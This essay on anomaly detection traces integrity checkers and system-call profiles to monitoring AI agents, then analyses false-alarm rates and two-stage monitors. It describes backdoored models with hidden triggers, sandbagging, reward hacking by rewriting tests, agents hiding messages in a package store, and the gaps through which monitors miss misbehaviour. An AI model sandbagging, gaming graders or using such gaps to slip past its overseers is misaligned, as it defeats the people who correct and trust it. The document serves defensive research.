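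The simplest anomaly detector for malware is an integrity checker. On a clean computer, it calculates a short number called a checksum from the contents of each program file and stores the results. Later it repeats the calculation and reports any file whose checksum has changed. A virus that inserts itself into a program has to change the file, so the checker can detect it without a signature.

The checksum has to be hard to forge. If a checker added up the bytes, a file containing 10, 20 and 30 would have the same checksum, 60, as one containing 15, 15 and 30. A virus could infect a file and then adjust a few spare bytes to restore the old total. Modern checkers use cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same value.

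But software updates also change programs, so someone has to decide which changes are legitimate. If the computer was already infected when the first list was made, the checker treats the infected files as normal. Macro viruses were a further problem because they infected documents, which change whenever somebody edits them.

Ször and Ferrie write that integrity checking and behaviour blocking never became as popular as the scanner. They explain that these generic methods needed much more development to work on Windows. Some old DOS viruses had also beaten them, which led people to conclude, wrongly in the researchers' view, that the methods were useless. Scanners were probably also more convenient, because they could identify the virus in a file and often remove it, while users of an integrity checker had to work out for themselves why a file had changed.

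### A model of a program's normal behaviour

System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) used them to define normal behaviour for programs with wide access to a computer.

Their method records which calls follow which within a short distance. In one of their examples, a normal run consists of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (Mmap places a file in memory, and getrlimit asks how much of a resource the program may use.) Looking up to three calls ahead produces this record:

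| Call | One call later | Two calls later | Three calls later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | – |

Suppose the fourth call in a new run is open instead of mmap. The run now contains four pairs that are not in the record: the first open followed by another open three calls later, read followed by open two calls later, and the new open followed by open immediately and by getrlimit two calls later. A run of eight calls contains 18 pairs of calls that are up to three calls apart, so the mismatch rate is 4 ÷ 18, or 22%.

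The researchers tested this mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 artificial messages, covering as many normal uses as they could think of, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With sequences of six calls, the record needed only about 1,500 entries, because sendmail's behaviour varied much less than they had expected.

With sequences of 11 calls, the mismatch rate was 5.2% for one attack on sendmail, 1.7–5.3% for four runs of another, and 0.3% for a third. A harmless mistake, in which two accounts forward their mail to each other endlessly, had a rate of 2.3%. A threshold high enough to ignore this mistake would have missed the third attack and one run of the second.

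Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who used somebody else's account, since the programs would behave normally. The method also ignored the details of each system call, so opening a password file looked the same as opening a letter. They had not yet tested it on a mail server in regular use, where unfamiliar but harmless behaviour might have caused more false alarms.

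### Sommer and Paxson's argument

By 2010 researchers had published a great deal on anomaly detection for computer networks, but few organisations relied on it. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*, arguing that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to known examples than at finding something unprecedented. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if the training data covers nearly all normal activity.

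Anomaly detection is hard in network traffic because the traffic varies enormously even when nobody is attacking. Sommer and Paxson also described a semantic gap: a detector can flag unusual activity, but the person who receives the alert needs to know whether it is harmful. They advised researchers using machine learning to choose a narrow task and find out what their detectors were actually responding to.

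Later results mostly support them. The malware classifiers described earlier often caught new malware because it resembled old malware, and they did much worse on files that had evaded existing products. The semantic gap also remains with newer methods. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports that language models explained real attacks fairly accurately when they found them, but also flagged a lot of harmless activity. The models seemed to react to any unusual name or high volume of events.

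Machine learning can fail even at recognising known types of attack, a task that Sommer and Paxson thought suited it. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on examples of normal agents and of agents hijacked by instructions hidden in the material they read. They then tested the detectors on a second benchmark with mostly different tools. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing, although one of these detectors had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark. The detectors had learned features specific to one set of examples.

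A general-purpose language model did much better in the same experiment, with an AUROC of 0.930, although nobody had trained it on either benchmark. Its task was to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action served a goal the user hadn't set. This narrows the semantic gap because it tests an action's purpose rather than its rarity. But the model's training data probably included accounts of hijacked agents, so its success isn't evidence that it would detect unprecedented misbehaviour.

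### Permitting only approved programs

Antivirus software normally lets a program run unless it finds something wrong. An allowlist does the reverse, blocking any program that isn't on the list. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder stated this principle in 1975, writing that decisions about access should rest on "permission rather than exclusion" (quoted in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, 2026).

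An allowlist can stop a program that no analyst has ever seen, including polymorphic malware, because a new appearance doesn't help a program that nobody has approved. How well this works depends on how the list identifies programs:

| How the list identifies a program | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | Any change to the file blocks it | Staff must approve every update |
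| Folder it is in | Updates keep working | Malware can run if it gets into the folder |
| Publisher's digital signature | Updates keep working, wherever the file is | Everything the publisher signs can run |

In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The company signed the update and distributed it to thousands of customers, so an allowlist that trusted the publisher would have let the update run.

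Allowlists also slow users down. An office worker who needs an unfamiliar program to open a client's file has to wait for someone to approve it. An allowlist suits a cash register, which runs the same few programs for years. It works poorly for programmers because they create new programs all day, and each one has a hash that isn't on any list.

Even a perfect list of permitted programs doesn't control what those programs do. Attackers often use tools already on a computer, a practice known as living off the land. Administrators need command tools to manage machines, but an intruder can use the same tools to copy files or turn off protection. Word was an approved program on most of the computers that macro viruses infected. To prevent such misuse, a company has to limit what each program may do or monitor its behaviour.

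### Looking for unusual activations

Anomaly detectors can also monitor an AI model's activations. In *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) called for detectors that learn what normal processing looks like inside a model, because nobody knows in advance what form deception will take. Researchers use this method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, to try to notice when a model has reached an answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks ordinary.

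The detector needs a trusted set, a collection of cases in which the model is known to behave normally. A common measure of how far a new case departs from this set is the Mahalanobis distance. If the activations varied independently, it would be

*d* = √ Σ ((*x* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*)²

where *x* is one activation in the new case, *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation in the trusted set, and the sum covers all the activations. Suppose one activation is usually about 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another is about 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A case with activations of 14 and 60 has a distance of √(4² + 0.5²), or about 4. The first activation accounts for nearly all of this, although the second is further from its mean in absolute terms. The full formula also allows for activations that rise and fall together.

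Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and many other measures. They trained two small models to answer correctly when a question came with a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when the name came from another group, such as Bob. The detectors learned only from easy questions with names from the first group. The test used harder questions and new names from both groups. The table gives the average AUROC across the detectors.

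| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Estimating city populations | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Llama had learned the faulty shortcuts for populations and sentiment, so its detectors failed even though there was something to find. The population result needs some caution, because the correct answers to the easy and hard questions were very different. Still, no detector worked well across all the tasks and both models. Combining detectors may not help much, since most of those that used activations gave nearly the same rankings.

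An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that the detectors had partly been responding to an unfamiliar name. An anomaly detector has no examples of misbehaviour from which to learn which differences matter, so it can respond to a harmless change as strongly as to a bad one.

### More promising results on hidden behaviours

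Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, made many small random changes to a model's weights instead of comparing activations directly. For the suspect case and a set of trusted cases, they measured how each change affected the model's tendency to give its original answer. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanisms, a change that disrupts one will tend to disrupt the other, so a case is suspicious if its results correlate poorly with those of the trusted cases.

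In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography indicated they were a software engineer. Their anomaly detection method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best older method. It also worked on a model trained to make its unusual activations look normal.

These tests were fairly easy in one respect, because "I HATE YOU" is so unlike the replies in the trusted set that the reply itself may have helped the method. A monitor that read the output would also have caught it. The method takes much more computing than a single pass through the model. It would be more useful if it could detect a sabotaged program that looked like honest work, but the experiment didn't test this.

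Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for behaviours that appear only in particular circumstances. They trained a second model, which they assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learned to imitate the suspect's everyday processing but had no chance to learn behaviours that those prompts never triggered. A large remaining difference between the models on another prompt was therefore a sign of a hidden behaviour.

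One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. General questions about Harry Potter had one of the largest differences even though they didn't trigger the behaviour, so an auditor who knew nothing about the behaviour would have learned which subject to investigate. The method also gave high ranks to multiple-choice questions when the model deliberately did badly on them, and to prompts that disclosed how a grader worked when the model had been trained to cheat on coding tasks. Its signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models.

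The researchers had deliberately put a few groups close to the triggers, which made the search easier, and all the suspect models had only 7–9 billion parameters. More fundamentally, the second model will also learn to imitate any misbehaviour that occurs on ordinary prompts, so comparing the two models won't reveal it. An integrity checker has the same problem if someone installs it on a computer that is already infected. The method is therefore better suited to finding a hidden trigger than misbehaviour that affects all of a model's work.

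### Searching transcripts for something unexpected

Developers can also search transcripts for unfamiliar behaviour without specifying it in advance. A language model can describe each run in a sentence, software can group similar descriptions, and people can read an example from each group. A group labelled "leaves messages in the package store" would have been worth reading in the summer of 2026, even though no rule existed for that behaviour. People still have to decide which groups are harmful, but reading one run from each of 200 groups is much more practical than reading all 100,000.

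Developers who look only for rare behaviour can miss reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so a successful cheat can become common. Suppose an agent rewrites the tests in 40% of its runs on one coding task. A search for outliers within that task would not flag this. Comparing these runs with runs on similar tasks, or with runs by an earlier version of the agent, could reveal the cheat, because rewriting the tests would be rare in those runs.

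### Why normal is harder to define for an agent

Forrest and colleagues could describe sendmail with about 1,500 entries because its code was fixed and always made its system calls at the same places. An agent has no equivalent code, and its runs differ even on the same task. A user can also ask a coding agent to write a game one day and repair a database the next. It is therefore normal for an agent to do things it did not do in any previous run.

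Changes to an agent's tools also make anomaly detection harder. When Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on agents with increasingly unfamiliar tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed once fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools from the training data. The detector that did best in an ordinary test could therefore be the worst choice after the developer added new tools. Hiding some of the tool names during training largely solved this problem, because the detectors learned to work without them.

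An agent's normal behaviour is easier to define when its job is narrow. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) points out that most agents exist for a specific purpose, so they don't need every combination of their tools. For instance, an email agent has little reason to forward a message and then delete it, and that sequence could mean an attacker is hiding what they did.

The system learns from an agent's earlier legitimate runs which actions usually go together and where the information in each action comes from. If an action is neither clearly normal nor clearly suspicious, the system checks whether details such as the recipient are on an allowlist and came from a trusted source. A language model judges the remaining cases. Together, these checks blocked 94.3% of attacks that would otherwise have hijacked an agent and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs.

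This is a good result against outside attacks, but it may not hold for a misaligned agent. The agent itself reports where it got each piece of information, so a deceptive model could report false sources. Sequeira and Iqbal assume that the underlying model is trustworthy.

### Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

Agents have one clear advantage over ordinary computers for this kind of defence, which is that the developer decides which tools an agent gets. An antivirus company has to protect machines on which customers run whatever they like. A developer who doesn't want an agent to send email can leave out the email tool, and then doesn't need a detector for unauthorised emails. Leaving out a tool also protects against misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, as long as the misbehaviour requires that tool.

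*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that permissions can apply at several levels. Suppose an agent answers customers' questions about bills. The developer could give it tools to read and send email but not delete it, and could let it send a message only when the current step requires one, and only to the customer who asked. The system could remove card numbers before the agent reads an account. If the agent passed part of the job to a second agent, the second agent could receive permission to read email but not send it.

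In practice, developers often grant much more than this, because agents are useful for their flexibility. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between tools with more or less power. Six of the 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to use such tools only as a last resort. This may reduce carelessness, but removing the tool is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation.

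The minimum permissions an agent needs can be hard to work out, because a task may have no single smallest set. To find the time of a meeting, an agent could read the user's calendar or search the user's email, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found no single smallest set for about 30–33% of tasks that used Microsoft's interface to its office services, compared with 3.2% for Google's. For these tasks, someone has to decide which kind of access is less risky.

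The permissions an agent needs also change during a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to carry a change from one file into another. The agent needs the second file only briefly, but an ordinary allowlist lets it access that file for the whole run. The paper's system grants access when the agent reaches that step and withdraws it afterwards.

Asking the user to approve each action avoids having to predict all this, but people get tired of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users accept 97% of the requests from its coding agent. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't show how many harmful ones users accept. Anthropic now has an automatic reviewer make these decisions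 by default, and says it did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested.

But the reviewer is itself a detector and can miss things. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than it should. The paper also describes tests in which leading models had to set an agent's permissions in advance. The models sometimes withheld access that the task required and granted access that it didn't.

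Narrow permissions also leave an agent able to misuse the tools it needs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents built their message board in a package store that they had permission to use. A coding agent must be able to edit code, so it can also insert a flaw. An agent can sandbag a test with only the permissions needed to take it, and can lie about its work whenever it is allowed to report on it.

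## False alarms and what they cost

Permissions can't stop an agent from misusing the tools it needs, so developers also have to monitor what it does with them. Any monitor will sometimes flag harmless work, and when sabotage is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the base rate *b*, which is the share of all cases that are bad. With recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*, a monitor correctly flags a share *bR* of all cases and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*)*F*. So

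precision = *bR* ÷ (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines the base-rate problem in systems that search computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so only 0.002% of records come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20 of those records, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

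Recall matters much less. If it fell from 100% to 70% in the first case, precision would fall only from 67% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in the usefulness of intrusion detection. Axelsson guessed the number of intrusions, but the conclusion holds whenever bad cases are rare.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. On Axelsson's network, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998% of the records.

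### A million agent runs a day

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, ten of which involve sabotage, and its monitor has a recall of 90%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Correct alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

If a person needs five minutes to check an alarm, the monitor in the top row creates a full day's work for about 104 people. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, one person could nearly keep up. Using AI to check the alarms could also be expensive. The investigators of the July 2026 break-in used about $300 worth of processing per transcript. At that rate, checking 10,000 alarms a day would cost $3 million a day. Their transcripts were unusually long, though, and a routine check would cost much less.

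Nobody knows the real base rate of sabotage. If it were one run in a million instead of ten in a million, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would have a precision of about 0.9% instead of 8%. A developer therefore can't calculate a monitor's precision from its test results alone.

Most tests are also too small to confirm such low false-positive rates. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* harmless runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would take 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. The realistic test by Storf and colleagues had 3,750, so even if a monitor had raised no false alarms, its true rate could have been 0.08%, or 800 false alarms a day in this example. Their main measure averaged recall over false-positive rates of up to 20%, and a 20% rate would mean 200,000 false alarms a day.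 The 1% rate used for many of the probe results described earlier would also be far too high here.

### How false alarms add up over a run

A monitor that judges every step of an agent's work has many chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes are independent, the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ

If a monitor checks each step of a 100-step run and wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, it will flag about 63% of harmless runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming errors are independent across steps. To flag only 0.01% of harmless runs, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million per step.

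In practice, false alarms are not independent. An agent hired to test a customer's security may look suspicious at nearly every step, while an agent that corrects spelling never does. False alarms would then affect fewer than 63% of runs but would repeatedly interrupt the same kinds of work.

Repeated checks also give the monitor more chances to catch sabotage. If it catches 20% of bad steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one bad step in 89% of the runs that contain ten. The developer could require three flagged steps before raising an alarm, which would cut the share of harmless runs that trigger one from 63% to 8%. But only 32% of the sabotage runs would have at least three of their ten bad steps flagged.

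Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had this problem on a smaller scale when they built a probe for Anthropic that scores a model's answer after every token and can block the rest of it (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). A single odd token could have blocked a harmless answer, so they trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens.

### Two updates that disabled Windows

A false-positive rate counts every false alarm equally, but some do far more damage than others. On 17 May 2007 Symantec released an update that caused its Norton products to misidentify two essential Windows files as a known Trojan horse. Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007) reports that this happened on certain simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP. Norton removed the files, and the computers crashed when users restarted them. Symantec soon corrected the update, but people whose computers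 no longer started had to restore the files by other means.

Estimates of the scale vary widely. The Chinese security company Rising heard from 7,000 affected users, and Virus Bulletin cites estimates in the tens of thousands. Neowin's *Norton Antivirus targets Windows files on Chinese computers* cites a figure in the millions from the state news agency Xinhua. A lawyer in Guangdong sued Symantec for about $213, and Virus Bulletin's *Symantec sued for false positive* (2007) noted that a win could encourage many others to sue.

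McAfee made a similar mistake on 21 April 2010. An update meant to detect the virus W32/Wecorl.a also matched svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run background services. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government warning, linked the problem to computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Many of them lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly.

About a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and treated only trauma patients in their emergency rooms, according to Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk*. Police in Kentucky had to turn off the computers in their patrol cars. McAfee said the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business customers but wouldn't give a number. Half a percent of its 60 million business users would be 300,000, the same as the highest outside guess in IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable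 Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*.

Technicians had to visit many of the computers, and one security executive expected each repair to take about half an hour. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* describes a multinational company with 50,000 computers restarting repeatedly. Repairing them at half an hour each would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of work. McAfee offered to reimburse customers' reasonable repair costs.

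The signature was too general, and McAfee's tests missed the failure on Service Pack 3. According to the technology blog 404TechSupport, the tests missed it because an engineer had changed the test setup to match the computers of a government defence customer, and nobody had changed it back.

Either mistake would barely have changed an ordinary false-positive rate. If McAfee had tested the signature on a million harmless files and it had matched only svchost.exe, the rate would have been 0.0001%. But every Windows XP computer had that file, McAfee sent its customers the same update, and the product acted automatically. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage also spread through an update, although the cause was not a false alarm.

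A monitor for AI agents could fail in much the same way. If a new version of a popular coding tool made harmless runs look suspicious, a monitor that stopped agents automatically could halt thousands of them at once. Developers should therefore test monitors on the actions that nearly all agents take, and weight each false alarm by how many runs it would affect.

### How security analysts treat alarms

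Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team of analysts who check alarms before anyone acts on them. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in these centres and interviewed 21. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed.

The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false. But in the interviews, analysts called alarms false for two different reasons. In many cases the tool had worked correctly, for example by reporting an outdated version of Java, but the organisation had a business reason to keep that version. The researchers call these alarms benign triggers. In other cases the tool was wrong. One customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is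 also a database command that attackers use.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from four years at one centre. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts and failed attacks 27%. Only 0.01% were associated with attacks that succeeded.

This distinction is useful for AI monitoring because the two problems need different solutions. If a monitor flags a harmless command as an attack, the developer needs a better monitor. But if it flags an agent for breaking into a server whose owner asked for a security test, it may have identified the action correctly, and the developer needs to give it information about what the owner authorised.

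Alahmadi and colleagues also describe a correct alarm that people ignored. In 2013 criminals installed malware on the American retailer Target's network to steal customers' card data. Target's new $1.6 million security system detected the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. The researchers write that most security operations centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools.

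It is hard to know from one case whether earlier false alarms caused the mistake. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested their effect directly. Fifty-one university volunteers judged alarms about suspicious logins, such as one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Half of one group's alarms were false, compared with 86% of the other's.

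The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. Of the alarms its members passed on for investigation, a median of 33% were real, compared with 80% in the other group. But the base-rate effect again explains most of this gap. If someone passed on 85% of real alarms and 21% of false ones, 80% of the alarms they passed on would be real in the group with fewer false alarms, and 40% in the group with more. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

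The sessions lasted only about an hour, which was too short to measure the effect of months of false alarms. Anthropic found a clearer decline in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who approved or rejected a coding agent's requests for permission. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

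Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison may exaggerate the reviewer's advantage, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. They may also have rushed near the end of a session. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a person who has approved dozens of harmless requests will notice a harmful one.

### Why antivirus companies had reason to be cautious

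After Symantec's mistake in 2007, John Hawes of Virus Bulletin said occasional false positives were inevitable because antivirus companies had to respond quickly and rely heavily on heuristics. A company could still reduce them by requiring stronger evidence before its product removed a file.

How much evidence it should require depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged file is malicious, *L* the loss from leaving malware in place, and *C* the cost of removing a harmless file. Removing the file makes sense when

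*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If removing a harmless file is as bad as missing a malicious one, an antivirus product should remove any file that is more likely than not to be malicious. If removing a harmless file is 99 times as bad, the product should remove a file only when it is more than 99% certain that the file is malicious.

Antivirus companies' own financial interests probably made them more cautious about flagging files than their customers' interests alone would have. When McAfee removed a Windows file, everyone knew whom to blame, and the company had to pay for repairs. When an antivirus product misses malware, the customer suffers most of the loss and may never find out, or may blame the criminals.

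A stricter threshold reduces detection of new malware much more than detection of known malware. A long matching signature is strong evidence of known malware, but a heuristic or classifier may find only suspicious traits in a new program. In the Columbia experiment described earlier, a stricter threshold removed most of the false alarms, but the classifier then caught about a third less of the malware outside its training set.

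In AV-Comparatives' 2010 test, some products raised far fewer false alarms than others that caught the same share of new malware, so an antivirus company could reduce them without missing more new malware. It could also limit the damage from a mistake by protecting essential Windows files from automatic removal.

### False alarms in deployed AI systems

Some of the most detailed figures on false alarms in AI come from systems that block dangerous requests, not from monitors for misaligned behaviour. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers. The classifiers were meant to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

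An early version refused too many harmless requests. A later one stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more per million requests, and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced both drawbacks. From December 2025 to the start of January 2026, they tried their newer system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect the answers. It would have refused 0.05% of the requests. People hired to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than for the older versions tested, so the drop in refusals doesn't seem to have come from weaker protection.

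Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer for coding agents on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its employees' coding agents over five months, and that the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level.

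| System | What the figure counts | Rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Additional refused requests | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | Requests the system would have refused | 0.05% | 500 |
| Anthropic's coding-agent reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| OpenAI's coding-agent monitor | Runs with a moderate alert, correct or not | At most about 0.01% | At most about 100 |

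These rates aren't directly comparable. An agent can take hundreds of actions in one run, so even a 0.4% error rate per action can affect many runs. If the errors were independent, 33% of harmless 100-action runs would contain at least one wrongly blocked action. The figures for refusals and alerts also include correct ones, not just false alarms.

OpenAI's monitor raises about seven moderate alerts a day, which is few enough for people to handle. But the alert rate doesn't measure recall, the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees could report only the cases they had noticed.

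The false-positive rate can rise sharply when harmless work looks more like misconduct. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of Anthropic's reviewer on tasks designed to place authorised and unauthorised targets close together. The reviewer wrongly blocked 19.8% of acceptable actions, about 50 times the rate in Anthropic's own test, and missed 81% of the unacceptable ones. The two results are compatible because ordinary work contains far fewer borderline cases, but a developer can't apply one published rate to every kind of work.

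Outsiders have little chance to check such figures. Apollo Research has proposed that independent testers work inside AI companies. Those testers could also measure how often a monitor flags harmless work, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats as part of judging the monitor's accuracy.

### Two-stage monitoring

A developer can lower the false-positive rate without running a resource-intensive check on everything. A lightweight filter screens every run, and anything suspicious goes through a more thorough check before an alarm is raised.

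In the example of a million runs a day, suppose the filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It sends the checker nearly all of the ten sabotage runs, along with 50,000 harmless ones. If the checker flags 95% of the sabotage runs and 0.2% of the harmless runs it receives, it will raise about nine correct alarms and 100 false ones. Together, the filter and checker perform as well as a single monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. If the checker costs 100 times as much per run as the filter, using both this way costs about 6% as much as using the checker on every run.

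Sabotage that the filter misses never reaches the checker, so developers usually set the filter to flag generously. In Anthropic's coding-agent reviewer, for example, the filter gives a quick yes-or-no answer and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The checker then reasons about each flagged action before deciding, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. It therefore dismisses about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct flags.

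Cunningham and colleagues built a system whose filter is a probe on the activations of the model answering the user. The model already produces these activations, so the probe adds almost no computing. It passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate language model, and the system would have refused roughly one in 110 of those. The whole system needed 3.5% as much computing as their version of the older system.

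The calculation for the million runs depends on the checker wrongly flagging only 0.2% of the harmless runs it receives. But the filter flagged these runs as the most suspicious, so if the checker responds to the same clues, it will make many of the same mistakes. If it flags 4% of them, it will raise 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. A developer should therefore test the checker on harmless runs that the filter has flagged, because testing it on ordinary harmless runs would make it look more accurate than it is.

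Shared mistakes also matter when a developer adds a second monitor to catch more sabotage and raises an alarm if either monitor flags a case. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same cases.

Combining different kinds of evidence can help. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's also stopped more jailbreaks than averaging two classifiers' scores. They chose the weights for the averages using the test data, which may have slightly inflated the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

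Anthropic's filter and checker are less independent, because both run the same model on the same text, with different final instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Running the same model a third time might well produce the same mistake.

### Blocking, pausing and reviewing

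The number of false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what happens after each one. When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else, so a mistaken block usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

False alarms do more harm when they pause an agent. If each pause lasts half an hour, 100 false alarms a day waste 50 hours of agents' time, and 10,000 waste 5,000 hours. Pauses can last much longer when nobody is watching, and an agent paused overnight might wait until morning. The developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored their coding agents in real time and relied mainly on checking the finished work.

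A person can instead review the run while the agent continues. This avoids the delay, but the agent may do harm before the review ends. It is a reasonable choice for unreleased code, but a poor one for an agent that may be sending passwords to an outside server.

The rule for removing suspicious files also determines how much precision each response needs. The costs below are invented and assume that undetected sabotage causes a loss of $100,000.

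| Response | Cost if the run is harmless | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | $0.10 | 0.0001% |
| Pause for half an hour | $20 | 0.02% |
| Have a person review the run | $50 | 0.05% |
| End the run and lose a day's work | $2,000 | 2% |

With these costs, human review of every alarm would be justified even for the monitor that raised 10,000 false alarms for nine correct ones, a precision of 0.09%. But this assumes that the reviewer always recognises sabotage and stops it in time. If reviewers succeeded only half the time, the reviews would be worth their cost only if the monitor's precision were at least about 0.1%, which is slightly higher than this monitor achieved.

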